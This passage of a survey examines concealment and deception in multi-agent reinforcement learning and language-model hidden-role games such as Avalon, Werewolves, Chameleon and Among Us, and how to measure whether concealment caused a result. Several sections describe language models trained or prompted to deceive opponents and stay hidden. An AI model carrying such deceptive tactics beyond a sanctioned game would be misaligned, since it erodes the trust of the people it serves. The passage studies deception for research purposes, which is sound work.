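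For a model, finding allies also seems to be a different skill from staying hidden. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding language models only for winning gave unstable results in several hidden-role games. Rewarding them directly for identifying each player's side was more reliable. In Avalon, the second method raised the accuracy of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from about 55% to 78%.

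In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) had more success with rewards for winning, perhaps because their models first learned to imitate winning players. They trained Qwen3-4B on three hidden-role games against Gemma 3 27B, then tested it on those games and three others. The table shows its win rates before and after the reward training, each based on 360 games. Qwen3-4B had not played against Qwen3.8-27B during training.

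| Side and opponent | After imitation only | After training on wins |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the hidden player, against Gemma | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Finding the hidden player, against Qwen3.8 | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Staying hidden, against Gemma | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Staying hidden, against Qwen3.8 | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The trained model was about 16 points better at finding the hidden player whichever opponent it faced. He and colleagues observed that it had learned to share information more openly, check claims against public evidence and coordinate its votes, all of which should help against any opponent. Its 22-point gain at staying hidden disappeared against the new opponent, so it had probably learned to exploit weaknesses specific to Gemma.

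## Hidden targets in capture-the-flag and robot pursuit games

A team that guards or attacks a place has to move there, usually in view of its opponent. In Physical Deception, the team gave up little by hiding its target, because only one agent had to be there. A team gives up more when it wants several members in the same place, as the defenders of a flag may.

### Defenders who know where the flag is

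Aggarwal and How study this situation in Graph Capture-the-Flag, where two teams move step by step around a network of 103 linked points. In the main version, three attackers start at the bottom of the map and two defenders at the top. The flag is at the end of one of three corridors, and only the defenders know which one until the attackers get close enough to see it. A tagged agent has to start again. The attackers win if they capture the flag within 16 steps. Since the map is up to 19 steps across, an attack on the wrong corridor leaves little time for another.

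Each attacker can see opponents within three steps and remembers what it has seen. If both defenders wait by the flag, an attacker that spots them can infer where the flag is before seeing it.

Defenders who gather at the flag guard it better but reveal where it is. As a simplified example, suppose the flag is equally likely to be in either of two corridors, and the attackers have time to try only one. They always capture an undefended flag, but succeed 70% of the time against one defender and 40% against two. If both defenders gather at the flag in full view, the attackers go there and succeed 40% of the time. If one defender stands in each corridor, the attackers have to guess, and they succeed 35% of the time. Gathering would be better if the defenders were hidden from the attackers, who would then succeed only 20% of the time. It would also be better, even in full view, if the second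 defender more than halved the attackers' chances.

One of the defences in Aggarwal and How's experiment reveals the flag's position to anyone who knows the defence and can see the whole formation, because no formation is used for more than one flag position. When the flag is on the right, the defenders cover the middle and right corridors. When it is in the middle, they follow a script called "rush". When it is on the left, they cover the left corridor, either by itself or with one other corridor. Aggarwal and How calculated this defence against seven scripted attacks, which commit to one corridor, split between two or sweep the map. If those scripts ignore where the defenders are, as their names suggest, the defenders had no reason to hide the flag's position.

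### Why the attackers minimise regret

The attackers could assume a probability for each flag position and choose the plan with the best average result. But defenders who choose where to hide the flag can exploit those assumed probabilities, so Aggarwal and How judge a plan by its regret, which is how much better the attackers could have done against the same defenders if they had known where the flag was:

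regret(plan, flag) = max over all plans p of V(p, flag) − V(plan, flag)

where V is the attackers' expected score. Minimax regret means choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

Suppose there are two possible flag positions, and the left one is harder to capture. The table gives each plan's regret and chance of capture.

| Plan | Capture, flag left | Capture, flag right | Regret, flag left | Regret, flag right | Largest regret |
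|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All go left | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Most go left | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Even split | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| All go right | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

If the attackers assume a 90% chance that the flag is on the right, they should all go right, which succeeds 81% of the time on average. But if the defenders then put the flag on the left, this plan never succeeds.

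The attackers could instead maximise their worst-case chance of a capture by sending most of the team left, which guarantees a chance of at least 0.35. Compared with an even split, this raises their chance by 0.05 if the flag is on the left but lowers it by 0.25 if the flag is on the right. Minimax regret favours the even split because it gives less weight to a flag on the left, which the attackers would probably fail to capture anyway. They can reduce their maximum regret further by splitting evenly two-thirds of the time and all going right otherwise. Their chance of a capture is then 0.20 lower on average than if they knew where the flag was, whichever side it is on.

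This can still make the attackers too cautious about a position that is very unlikely, for example because the terrain there is hard to cross. Aggarwal and How's main method therefore limits how far the probabilities can shift. With a limit of 15%, any set of positions whose assumed probabilities total 15% or less must stay at or below 15%, while the other probabilities can change freely. In the example, the left position could rise from 10% to at most 15%. Sending everyone right would then have an average regret of at most 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.06, and would again be the best plan.

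### Results against three fixed defences

Aggarwal and How trained attackers by reinforcement learning with four different aims:

- the best average score, assuming probabilities of 10% for left, 35% for right and 55% for middle;
- the smallest worst regret, with no limit on the probabilities;
- the smallest worst regret, with the 15% limit;
- the best worst-case score, with the 15% limit.

For the last three aims, the training program repeatedly shifted the flag probabilities toward those worst for the attackers by the relevant measure. The researchers repeated the experiment 24 times, each time starting all four methods from the same network and random seed. A capture scores 1 and running out of time scores −1, so a difference of 0.1 in score corresponds to 5 percentage points in capture rate.

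The table shows the worst regret of the limited-regret method minus that of each alternative, with 95% confidence intervals. A negative number means the limited-regret method did better. Each defence comes from an equilibrium between the scripted strategies, calculated for attackers with the aim shown.

| Defence calculated for | Compared with average score | Compared with unlimited regret | Compared with worst-case score |
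|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | −0.183 (−0.325 to −0.039) | −0.628 (−0.701 to −0.552) | +0.013 (−0.033 to +0.057) |
| Unlimited regret | −0.146 (−0.288 to −0.005) | −0.039 (−0.093 to +0.013) | +0.033 (−0.012 to +0.078) |
| Limited regret | −0.155 (−0.276 to −0.038) | −0.059 (−0.114 to −0.004) | +0.005 (−0.036 to +0.046) |

Training with limited regret beat training for the average score against all three defences, by the equivalent of 7 to 9 percentage points in capture rate, with no measurable loss in the score averaged over all the permitted probabilities. It had a large advantage over unlimited regret against only one defence. In one run against that defence, the unlimited method trained mainly on the unlikely left flag at 13 of its 14 checkpoints and ended with a worst regret of 1.15, compared with 0.33 for the limited method.

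The experiment found no clear difference between minimising regret and maximising the worst-case score when both used the 15% limit. This suggests that much of the benefit came from preparing for shifted probabilities rather than from using regret. Aggarwal and How then designed a second map to separate the two methods, making the middle flag harder to reach and the right flag easier. As in the hand-worked example, minimising regret directed training toward the easy flag, while maximising the worst-case score directed it toward the hard one. Against the defence calculated for the average score, minimising regret lowered the worst regret by 0.065, and maximising the worst-case score raised the worst score by 0.044. Each method did better on its own measure, so the choice depends on whether the attackers care more about limiting regret or raising their worst score.

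These results are about the attackers, who have to find the hidden flag. The defenders followed fixed mixtures of scripts, so they couldn't learn to hide the flag better. Aggarwal and How did not measure how much the attackers learned from watching the defenders.

### Robots that feint at one target and strike another

*Modeling Deception in Multi-Robot Target-Attacker-Defender Game via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies robots that try to reach targets while avoiding defenders. The attackers hide which target they intend to reach. An attacker can change its goal on the way, so it can draw a defender toward one target and then turn toward another.

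Gou and colleagues divide an attacker's decisions into two levels. They use multi-agent reinforcement learning for the high-level deceptive strategy and optimal control, which calculates efficient movements from a model of the robot, for the motion, so the learning algorithm doesn't also have to learn how to steer. Efficient motion also makes a feint more convincing, because a robot driving straight at a decoy moves just as it would if the decoy were its real target.

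The reward for the learned part has three components: hitting a target, switching the defenders' belief about where the attacker is going, and gaining a better position. Hitting a target is the aim, but it comes late and may be rare early in training. The other two components reward progress toward it.

Misleading a defender about the target isn't enough if the defender can still reach the real one first. Suppose two targets, A and B, are 10 metres apart, with a defender halfway between them. An attacker is 8 metres from each target, and both robots move at the same speed. If the attacker drives 1 metre toward A and the defender follows, the defender is 6 metres from B and the attacker is 7.8 metres away, so the defender would still win a race to B. If the feint lasts 4 metres, the defender is 9 metres from B and the attacker is 8.1 metres away, so the attacker can turn and get there first.

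A defender that expects a feint can defeat it here by moving partway toward A. If it moved 2 metres during the 4-metre feint, it would be 3 metres from A and 7 from B, closer than the attacker to both, so it could protect both targets without guessing which one the attacker wants. If it stayed in the middle, it would be 5 metres from A and the attacker only 4. A slower defender, or one facing several attackers, might not be able to protect both targets this way.

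Gou and colleagues tested their method in simulated games with one to three attackers, ranging from two targets and one defender to six targets and four defenders. Deception raised the attackers' success rate by over 70% on average compared with non-deceptive strategies. This is probably a relative increase, which would raise a success rate of 30% to over 51%. The comparison measures the effect of deception as a whole, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the belief-switch reward. Gou and colleagues also ran the method on real robots that can drive in any direction.

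### Decoy agents and the cost of using them

A team can also mislead an observer about which of its members matter. In *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025) simulate a network of five agents under cyberattack, some real and some decoys. Each agent can wait, defend itself or reset. An adversary watches them and tries to work out which are real using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour.

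To make a particular decoy look real, the planner maximises

Σ [r(s, a) x(s, a) − β (x(s, a) − x_target(s, a))²]

where r is the task reward, x is how often the agents take action a in state s (with later steps counting for less), and x_target is the pattern of behaviour that would suggest the wrong agent. A larger penalty weight β makes the agents follow that pattern more closely at the expense of the task. Two variants of the formula aim to make the observer pick any wrong agent, or to make a real agent and a decoy look equally important. The table shows results for one real agent and four decoys, at the weights Kim and colleagues highlight. Without deception, the observer found the real agent in at least 99 of 100 runs.

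| Aim of the deception | β | Runs in which the observer picked the real agent | Task reward kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong agent looks real | 0.4 | 0 of 100 | 98.04% |
| A chosen decoy looks real | 0.02 | 0 of 100 | 99.95% |
| The real agent and a decoy look alike | 50 | 36 of 100 | 99.99% |

The weights aren't comparable across the three aims, and a larger weight doesn't always mislead the observer more. When the aim was to make any wrong agent look real, the observer never picked the real agent at β = 0.4 but picked it in 42 runs at β = 0.9.

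The low cost is partly due to how Kim and colleagues set up the task. A decoy's rewards and costs are only 1% of a real agent's, so its high-cost actions are barely penalized. Misdirection raised costs much more in *Adversarial Decision-Making in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Systems*, where the blue team is a single decision maker that has to disturb its own movements to mislead red. As blue gave misdirection more weight, its cost on the main task rose from 0.33 to 1.32.

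### When the opponent expects a feint

The two-corridor example also shows how planting a false target compares with spreading out. Suppose the defenders can gather at the empty corridor as a bluff. The table gives the attackers' chance of a capture if they go to the corridor where the defenders gather and if they go to the other one.

| Defenders' strategy | Attackers follow the defenders | Attackers go the other way |
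|---|---|---|
| Both at the flag | 40% | 0% |
| Both at the empty corridor | 0% | 100% |
| One in each corridor | 35% (a guess) | 35% (a guess) |
| Both at the flag with probability 5/7, otherwise both at the empty corridor | 29% | 29% |

A constant bluff works perfectly against attackers who believe it, but once they expect it, it works worse than not trying to hide the flag. Spreading out gives the same result whether or not the attackers know the plan.

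An occasional bluff can do better than either, even if the attackers know exactly how often it happens. At odds of 5 to 2, the attackers gain nothing by changing how they respond. But the defenders have to bluff together, so they need a shared random choice that the attackers can't see, like Ann and Ben's coin in the matching game. If each defender decided separately with the same odds, they would often end up in different corridors, and the attackers would succeed about 35% of the time, no less often than if the defenders split up on purpose. If the attackers learned the outcome of the shared choice, they would succeed 57% of the time.

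Inside information also weakened the blue team's misdirection. The red team has agents who can find out which pattern blue is using and gradually change it. After two rounds, the misdirection had almost disappeared, although this assumes that blue keeps accepting the altered pattern.

Kim and colleagues leave observers that expect deception to future work. Such an observer could rule out their chosen decoy if it knew that the most important-looking agent was always a decoy. Making a real agent and a decoy look alike is less effective against a naive observer but should work better against a suspicious one, because knowing about the trick doesn't reveal which of the two is real.

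Some researchers do account for the opponent's reasoning. Li (2020), in *Multi-agent Deception in Attack-Defense Stochastic Game*, has a team of defenders simulate several steps of an attacker's responses before choosing how to mislead it. Mareddy and Maity (2025), in *Learning Deceptive Strategies in Adversarial Settings*, train both sides. A robber learns to use fake targets while a police officer learns to infer where the robber is really going, so the robber can't rely on the officer believing every feint.

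## How these tasks differ from other cooperative-competitive benchmarks

Many popular benchmarks, such as the pursuit games, set a team against an opponent, but in most of them the team has little to hide. A high score therefore shows that the team can coordinate or fight, but doesn't show whether it can conceal its intent.

One way to check whether a benchmark tests concealment of intent is to ask whether the team's best play would change if the adversary couldn't see what the team does. In Physical Deception it would, because one agent would still go to the target but the other would have no reason to cover the decoy.

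This test lets in too many tasks, because an opponent may watch a team just to find out where its members are. Prey could ignore a predator that couldn't see it, so its best play would change too, even though it has no secret. Four further questions help to separate the two cases:

- Does the team hold a secret that affects how it should play?
- Can the opponent infer the secret from the team's behaviour?
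- Does the opponent learn, so that it can come to exploit a readable team?
- Does the team's score depend on keeping the secret?

The table below applies these questions to the tasks from earlier sections and to seven other benchmarks. Keep-away and Predator-prey are particle worlds like Physical Deception. *Google Research Football* (2019) simulates a football match. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), or SMAC, uses small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, with a separate agent controlling each unit. *StarCraft+* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets learning algorithms control both armies in an arena called SC2BA. *MATE* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) sets cameras against vehicles that try to deliver cargo unseen. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) has language models play 22 social games, and the table includes the most relevant one, Chameleon.

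| Task | Team's secret | Can the opponent infer it? | Does the opponent learn? | Does the score depend on keeping it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | How the shared coin landed | Only after the round | Assumed to play perfectly | Yes |
| Physical Deception | The target | Yes | Usually | Partly |
| Keep-away | The target | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Races between Alice and Bob | Alice's goal | Yes | Yes | Partly |
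| Covert communication | The message | Yes, if the code is weak | Yes | Yes |
| Decrypto | The keywords | Yes, from hints | Not between games | Yes |
| Avalon | Who Merlin is | Yes | In some studies | Yes |
| Among Us | Who the impostors are | Yes | Not between games | Yes |
| Rescue the General | Red's role, or where blue is heading | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Graph Capture-the-Flag | Where the flag is | Yes | Yes | Partly |
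| Robot pursuit | The intended target | Yes | In some studies | Partly |
| Predator-prey | None | – | Yes | No |
| Google Research Football | The next pass or run | Briefly | Depends on the set-up | A little |
| SMAC | The next move | It doesn't try | No | No |
| SC2BA | The next move, units out of sight | Briefly | In one of two modes | A little |
| MATE | Where the cargo is going | Yes | In some experiments | Indirectly |
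| Chameleon (SocialGym) | The secret word | Yes | Not between games | Yes |

Keep-away is the task most similar to Physical Deception. The score in Keep-away depends only partly on secrecy because an adversary that has identified the target must still push the agents off it.

### Chases, football matches and battles

In Lowe and colleagues' version of Predator-prey, a team of slow predators chases a faster adversary around obstacles and earns a reward for each collision. Each side's goal is known to the other. Prey that always dodged left would soon be caught, so being unpredictable helps, but a surprising turn hides only the next move. Predators trained with MADDPG collided with prey trained with DDPG 16.1 times per episode, compared with 10.3 when the methods were swapped. That difference reflects how well each side chased and fled.

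Football players hide their intentions, but only for a moment. In the drill that Ma and colleagues used, three attackers start at the edge of the penalty box, and the middle one has the ball and faces a defender. That player might feint to one side to open up a pass to the other. Suppose an attack scores 10% of the time when the defenders read the pass and 15% when they don't. Perfect disguise would add at most 5 percentage points, while finishing twice as well would add 10 even if the defenders read every pass.

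In Google Research Football, the opponents may not be trying to predict passes. They can be built-in bots or trained agents, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025). Pan and colleagues classify both Google Research Football and SMAC as fully cooperative, which makes sense if the opponent is a fixed part of the environment.

SMAC's opponent is even more passive than it looks. It supposedly plays at StarCraft's "very difficult" level, but an experiment in *SMAClite* (2023) casts doubt on this. In three scenarios, agents that chose random actions faced the opponent at each difficulty level, with the same random seed, and their rewards were identical to at least ten decimal places. Removing the computer player altogether made no difference either. The enemy units appear to receive one order at the start, to advance on a point and attack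 whatever they meet. They never infer a team's plan, so the team loses nothing by making it obvious.

The team barely has to watch its opponent either. Li and colleagues cite a finding that two leading algorithms did about as well when each agent observed only its own ID and the time step as when it had all the available information. Agents with so little information can only be following a memorised sequence of actions. Later versions of SMAC are designed to prevent this. According to *HLSMAC* (2025), SMACv2 generates new scenarios so that agents have to respond to what they observe, and SMAC-Hard varies the opponent's strategy. These changes make the battles harder to exploit, but the team still has no goal to hide.

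### StarCraft with an opponent that learns

SC2BA has ten scenarios with 3 to 25 units on each side. Each unit has a sight range of 9 and a shooting range of 6. Teams earn reward for damaging and killing enemies and lose it for their own injuries and deaths, with further penalties for defeats and draws.

In the paired mode, both teams keep learning as they fight. Li and colleagues had eight algorithms play each other in the seven scenarios with equal forces. Win rates rose and fell as the two sides adapted, whereas many algorithms win nearly every battle in SMAC. No algorithm came first in every scenario. Team size mattered more than the choice of algorithm. With five marines against six, even the best algorithm lost almost every battle to the one that had done worst with equal forces.

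In the mixed mode, a team faces one of nine frozen opponents in each battle, eight trained and one built in. This adds variety, but none of the nine can adapt to a team that reveals its intent.

Both modes produced stronger teams than training against the built-in opponent did, and paired training produced slightly stronger teams than mixed training. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to opponents that keep adapting. However, their paired experiments ran for 10 million steps, and they recommend only 2 million for the mixed mode, so longer training may also explain it.

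SC2BA shows that a learning opponent makes a benchmark harder, but it provides little evidence about concealment. Each army knows that the other wants to destroy it. An opponent could learn to punish a predictable formation, but a team could also raise its win rate without hiding its intent, by positioning its units better or concentrating its fire.

### Vehicles with secret destinations

MATE comes closer to the tasks in earlier sections because each loaded vehicle has a secret destination. The vehicles carry cargo between four warehouses in the corners of a flat world, while the cameras stay in place but can turn and zoom. A camera that sees a vehicle can observe the vehicle's position, its sensing range and whether it is loaded, but not its top speed or destination.

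The vehicle's route can still reveal its destination. If a loaded vehicle leaves the lower-left warehouse and drives along the bottom edge, the lower-right warehouse is the obvious guess, and a camera near there could turn toward it. Teammates can't see each other's destinations either, but they can share them through a message channel that the cameras don't have access to.

The reward makes staying out of sight more important than hiding the destination. Each delivery earns a fixed payment and a bounty of roughly equal size. The bounty shrinks with time, and shrinks further if a camera detects the vehicle. A vehicle behind an obstacle avoids the detection penalty even if its destination is obvious. A misleading route takes longer, which reduces the bounty, so hiding the destination increases the reward only if it keeps the cameras pointed elsewhere long enough to make up for the detour.

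Pan and colleagues first trained the vehicles against cameras that followed a greedy rule. Vehicles that could send messages did better, and some became "distractors" while others became "running backs". This resembles the diversion in FortAttack, except that the greedy cameras could not learn to ignore a distractor.

Pan and colleagues also trained the two sides together, with the cameras' reward exactly opposite to the vehicles'. They measured exploitability, the average amount each side could gain by switching to its best response to the other. Two of the three methods for training both sides led to lower exploitability than training against a fixed opponent. But exploitability includes every kind of weakness, so the improvement could have come from less readable routes or just from faster deliveries and better camera work.

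### Secrets in conversation

Many of SocialGym's 22 games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no teams or no hidden information. In its six hidden-role games, one language model plays every member of one team and a different model plays the other team. He et al. tested ten models, the strongest being GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o. All ten are well behind the best models of late 2026.

SocialGym's version of Chameleon, the party game SNEAK is based on, has four Citizens who know the secret word and one Chameleon who doesn't. Everyone gives a clue, then discusses and votes on who the Chameleon is. If the Chameleon is caught, it can still try to guess the word.

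Five of the ten models sometimes gave the secret word itself as a clue. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never did, but they named it during the discussion in 70% and 96% of their games, respectively. In one game, GPT-5-mini's Citizens hinted at "rugby" with "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout", and then one explained that all four clues pointed to rugby. In games where nobody had given the word as a clue, a caught Chameleon guessed it 63% of the time if someone named it in the discussion and 15% of the time otherwise.

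The prompt may be part of the cause. It listed the Chameleon among the players in the discussion but included no warning to the Citizens that the Chameleon would read what they wrote. SNEAK's instructions had a similar omission.

Keeping the word secret also seems to be a different skill from winning. Across the ten models, ratings in the hidden-role games had a correlation of 0.81 with MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, but only 0.32 with PrivacyLens, a test of recognising when private information shouldn't be shared. Success at keeping the word out of the clues in Chameleon had a correlation of 0.76 with PrivacyLens, and correlations between 0.34 and 0.51 with MMLU-Pro and another knowledge test. Ten models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but the results are a reason to score secrecy separately from winning.

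He and colleagues also measured how much public conversation helps a team whose enemies are listening. In Werewolves, the villagers have to find two hidden werewolves, and one villager, the Seer, can secretly inspect other players. Without the discussion phase, the werewolves' win rate rose from 56% to 73%. It was still 69% when each player could reason privately instead, so the villagers benefited mainly from hearing each other. Talking in public helped them more than being overheard hurt them, but the experiment can't show how large that harm was, because it removed discussion for both sides at once.

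The models did not learn during the tournament. In a separate experiment, GPT-5-mini read ten of its own Werewolves games and wrote itself a strategy guide. With the guide, its werewolves won 67% of games against villagers that had no guide, up from 37%. The villagers had no chance to study the new tactics, so the gain may not last against opponents that adapt.

### One name, several tasks

Even two experiments on "Physical Deception" may not be testing the same thing. The next table compares four versions.

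| Version | Agents against adversaries | Team's reward | What the agents observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowe and colleagues | 2 v 1 or 4 v 1 | Depends on distances, at every step | All positions |
| Ghiya and Sycara | 2 v 1 or 3 v 1 | For covering landmarks and keeping the adversary away from the target | Their surroundings and teammates' messages |
| Ma and colleagues | 2 v 1 or 4 v 2 | Only when someone occupies the target | Usually only what is within 0.5 units |
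| Aydeniz and colleagues | 3 v 1 | Depends on distances, paid at the end of the episode | Only part of the world |

Hiding the target helps the team less when there is a second adversary. With four landmarks, one adversary with no information finds the target a quarter of the time. Two adversaries that go to different landmarks find it half the time, even if the team reveals nothing.

The form of the reward can change which tricks are worth learning. Suppose an agent stops 0.2 units short of the target, without occupying it, and this sends the adversary to a decoy one unit from the target. The team scores −0.2 + 1 = 0.8 at that step under the distance reward, but nothing under a reward that counts only occupation. Ghiya and Sycara's agents learned to stop short like this, which an occupation reward would have discouraged.

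Agents that see only part of the world may first have to search for the landmarks, so a low score may mean that they never reached the target rather than that they revealed it to the adversary.

The versions also differ in who knows the target. In the variant by Oguntola and colleagues, even the team's agents have only indirect information about the target. Aydeniz and colleagues describe agents and an adversary competing for a shared landmark, with a reward that encourages the agents to block the adversary. They don't mention that the target is hidden from the adversary. If the adversary knows where to go, covering a decoy is pointless, and the task is about blocking instead of concealment.

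Predator-prey varies even more. The team chases the adversary in Lowe and colleagues' version but flees from it in Ma and colleagues' version, so a method that makes a team better at escaping could do very well in the second without being tested in the first.

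## How to tell whether concealment produced the result

Even when a task rewards secrecy, a team may win because it hid its intent, moved well, or faced a weak opponent. Any of these can raise the team's reward, so a higher reward doesn't show which one caused it.

### When the adversary does worse than guessing

In Physical Deception with two landmarks, an adversary that picked one at random and always got there would find the target half the time. The DDPG adversary that Lowe and colleagues tested against a MADDPG team succeeded in only 16.4% of episodes. That success rate is the product of two others:

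P(at the target) = P(reaches a landmark) × P(right landmark, given that it reaches one)

The adversary reached the target landmark in 16.4% of episodes. If it always reached one of the two landmarks, it went to the wrong one 83.6% of the time, and the team had deceived it in the strict sense. It could have found the target 83.6% of the time by always going to the landmark it didn't choose. If it chose at random, it reached a landmark in only 32.8% of episodes. The published rates fit either explanation because they count both going to the decoy and going nowhere as failures.

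Another of Lowe and colleagues' tasks suggests that many of the failures happened because agents didn't reach any landmark. In cooperative communication, a speaker tells a listener which of three landmarks to visit, and nobody tries to mislead anyone. With five older learning methods, the listener reached the right landmark in only 13.6% to 32.0% of episodes, all below the one in three expected from going to a random landmark. Lowe and colleagues saw listeners ignore the speaker and move to the middle of the landmarks. Agents can therefore do worse than chance even when nobody is deceiving them.

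However, concealment can also keep an adversary from reaching the target, because an adversary that can't tell which landmark is the target may wait between them. The DDPG adversary succeeded 38.6% of the time against a DDPG team, which often led it to the target, so the MADDPG team's behaviour probably did lower the adversary's success. Separating confusion from poor navigation would require knowing how often the adversary reached the decoy and how well a similar adversary did when it couldn't watch the team.

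### When two measures disagree

Ma and colleagues recorded the task reward and how often agents occupied the target. The table gives their results for two agents and one adversary, trained separately, when all three start at the centre of the world.

| Extra reward for being | Task reward | Target occupancy per step |
|---|---|---|
| No extra reward | 59.39 ± 21.10 | 0.67 ± 0.09 |
| Predictable to self | 98.90 ± 17.71 | 0.62 ± 0.02 |
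| Predictable to team | 74.06 ± 21.58 | 0.72 ± 0.10 |
| Surprising to adversaries | 87.55 ± 15.35 | 0.68 ± 0.07 |

The self-predictable agents earned the highest task reward but had the lowest target occupancy, while the agents rewarded for being predictable to teammates had the highest occupancy. The team loses points when the adversary occupies the target, so the self-predictable agents may have spent less time there but kept the adversary away more often. They may also just have been at the target together less often. Occupancy seems to count two agents at the target twice, since it exceeds 1 in some of Ma and colleagues' other tests, but the team earns its reward only once.

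Both differences between the two kinds of agent are only about one standard error, so they could also be noise. The evidence is firmer when agents start in random positions. Agents rewarded for being predictable to teammates then had a task reward of 101.72, while agents rewarded for curiosity about their own view had 68.80, a gap of about 3.2 standard errors. Both had an occupancy of 0.99, so something other than the recorded occupancy must have differed. A count of the adversary's time at the target would show whether concealment was responsible, but Ma and colleagues didn't publish one.

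With four agents and two adversaries starting at the centre, the self-predictable agents had the highest occupancy of any group, 0.96, and the lowest reward, 129.07. A researcher who chose the measure after seeing the results could therefore rank this method first or last.

### What each measure misses

| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary's success compared with chance | Whether the adversary finds the secret more often than a guesser would | Whether it failed through confusion or lack of skill |
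| Probability the adversary gives the truth | How much it has learned, even if it hasn't acted yet | Whether it can use what it knows |
| Reward lost to concealment | What the team gives up in order to hide | Whether the hiding works |
| Miscommunications and interceptions, counted separately | Whether teammates understand each other and whether the opponent understands them | How close each wrong guess came |

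Comparing the adversary's success rate with chance matters because chance depends on the task. When both sides trained with MADDPG, Lowe and colleagues' adversary succeeded 39.2% of the time with two landmarks and 28.3% with four. An adversary that picked a landmark at random and always reached it would succeed 50% of the time with two landmarks and 25% with four. The trained adversary therefore did worse than chance with two landmarks and slightly better than chance with four, even though its success rate was lower with four.

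Researchers also need the spread of the adversary's probabilities, because an average can hide how often the team revealed its target. If an adversary always gives the true landmark a probability of 0.5, the team has kept it uncertain. An adversary that is certain of the right landmark in half the episodes and certain of the wrong one in the rest also averages 0.5, but the team has revealed the target half the time.

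To measure how much reward a team loses by concealing its intent, researchers can train one team against an adversary that can't see it and another against an adversary that can. The first team has no reason to hide its intent. Researchers then test both teams against the same adversary, which can't see either team, and the difference between their rewards is the reward lost to concealment. A small difference may mean that the second team learned to hide its intent without losing much reward, or that it never learned to hide it.

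Decrypto counts miscommunications and interceptions separately. Researchers can do the same in movement tasks by counting how often both teammates go to the same landmark by mistake and how often the adversary finds the target. A team that moved at random would reveal nothing, but its lack of coordination would show up in the first count.

### A test in five steps

Together, the following steps can show whether a result came from concealment rather than from good movement or weak opponents. Neither Lowe and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues took the first two steps.

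1. Hide the team's movements from the adversary and compare the results. The safest way is to train a second adversary that never receives the team's positions. Blanking out those positions for an adversary that has already trained is quicker, but it might fail just because the input is unfamiliar. The unseeing adversary's success rate is a better baseline than one divided by the number of landmarks, because it allows for slow movement and missed arrivals.
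2. Train a best-response adversary against the frozen team. If watching the team gave the original adversary no advantage, either the team revealed nothing or the adversary hadn't learned to read it. A new adversary that trains from scratch, with a memory, can often tell these apart. Abadi and Andersen trained five new Eves for each team, and Strouse and colleagues trained ten Bobs for each Alice. Researchers who keep only the best adversary should score it on fresh episodes, so that they don't reward a lucky run. Even then, the result is a minimum, since a better learner might find a leak that this one missed.
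3. Use cross-play, changing the opponents and the teammates separately. New opponents show whether a trick works on an adversary that hasn't seen it. New teammates show whether coordination depends on a habit that only the original partners share.
4. Probe the adversary's beliefs during the episode. If it identifies the target early but arrives late, the team outran it and didn't hide the target from it.
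5. Repeat everything with several random seeds and report each result.

The third step is easy to get wrong. In Ma and colleagues' cross-play test of Keep-away, with four agents on each side, agents rewarded for surprising adversaries scored 27.24 ± 4.48, and agents with no extra reward scored −2.80 ± 2.91. The difference is about 5.6 standard errors, far clearer than in the ordinary version of the test. But if both the teammates and the adversaries were unfamiliar, the score can't show whether the rewarded agents were better at working with new teammates or at confusing new adversaries.

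As for the fifth step, Lowe and colleagues trained Physical Deception agents with ten seeds but published only averages, which don't show how much results varied between training runs. That variation can be much larger than the chance variation between test episodes. With 1,000 episodes, chance would typically shift a success rate of 39.2% by about 1.5 percentage points.

### An invented example

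Suppose researchers train a "hiding" team against an adversary that watches it and an "open" team against an adversary that can't see it. One of two landmarks is the target, and the adversary earns a reward only by reaching it, so it gains nothing by waiting between the landmarks. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Team | Adversary | At target | At decoy | At neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
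| Hiding | The one it trained with | 20% | 22% | 58% |
| Hiding | New, can't see the team | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Hiding | New, watches the team | 61% | 34% | 5% |
| Open | New, can't see the team | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Open | New, watches the team | 90% | 5% | 5% |

The adversary in the first row finds the target only 20% of the time, but this overstates how well the hiding team concealed it, because the adversary navigated poorly. It reached a landmark in just 42% of episodes and was right in about half of those.

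Watching the open team raises a new adversary's success from 47% to 90%, while watching the hiding team raises it only to 61%. The hiding team therefore reduces the adversary's gain from watching by about two-thirds, from 43 percentage points to 14.

Suppose the open team reaches the target in 97% of episodes and the hiding team in 93%, whichever adversary it faces. If the team's score is its own success rate minus the adversary's, the hiding team scores 0.93 − 0.20 = 0.73 against the adversary it trained with. It scores 0.32 against a competent one that watches, so 0.41 of its original score came from facing a weak opponent. The open team scores only 0.07 against the same kind of competent adversary, so hiding adds 0.25, after subtracting the 0.04 lost by missing the target more often. Good movement explains none of that advantage, because the open team reaches the target slightly more often.

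The 61% average doesn't accurately describe any of the five hiding teams, whose separate results are 50%, 52%, 55%, 58% and 90%. Four of them hide the target fairly well, while the fifth gives away as much as the open team.

### Winning without deceiving

The same confusion arises with language models. In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026), a benchmark called AmongUs-X measures beliefs in a text version of Among Us. Before and after each discussion, every player says how likely each of the others is to be an impostor. An impostor's deceptive efficacy is the average fall in the crewmates' suspicion of it:

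ΔS = average of (suspicion before discussion − suspicion after discussion)

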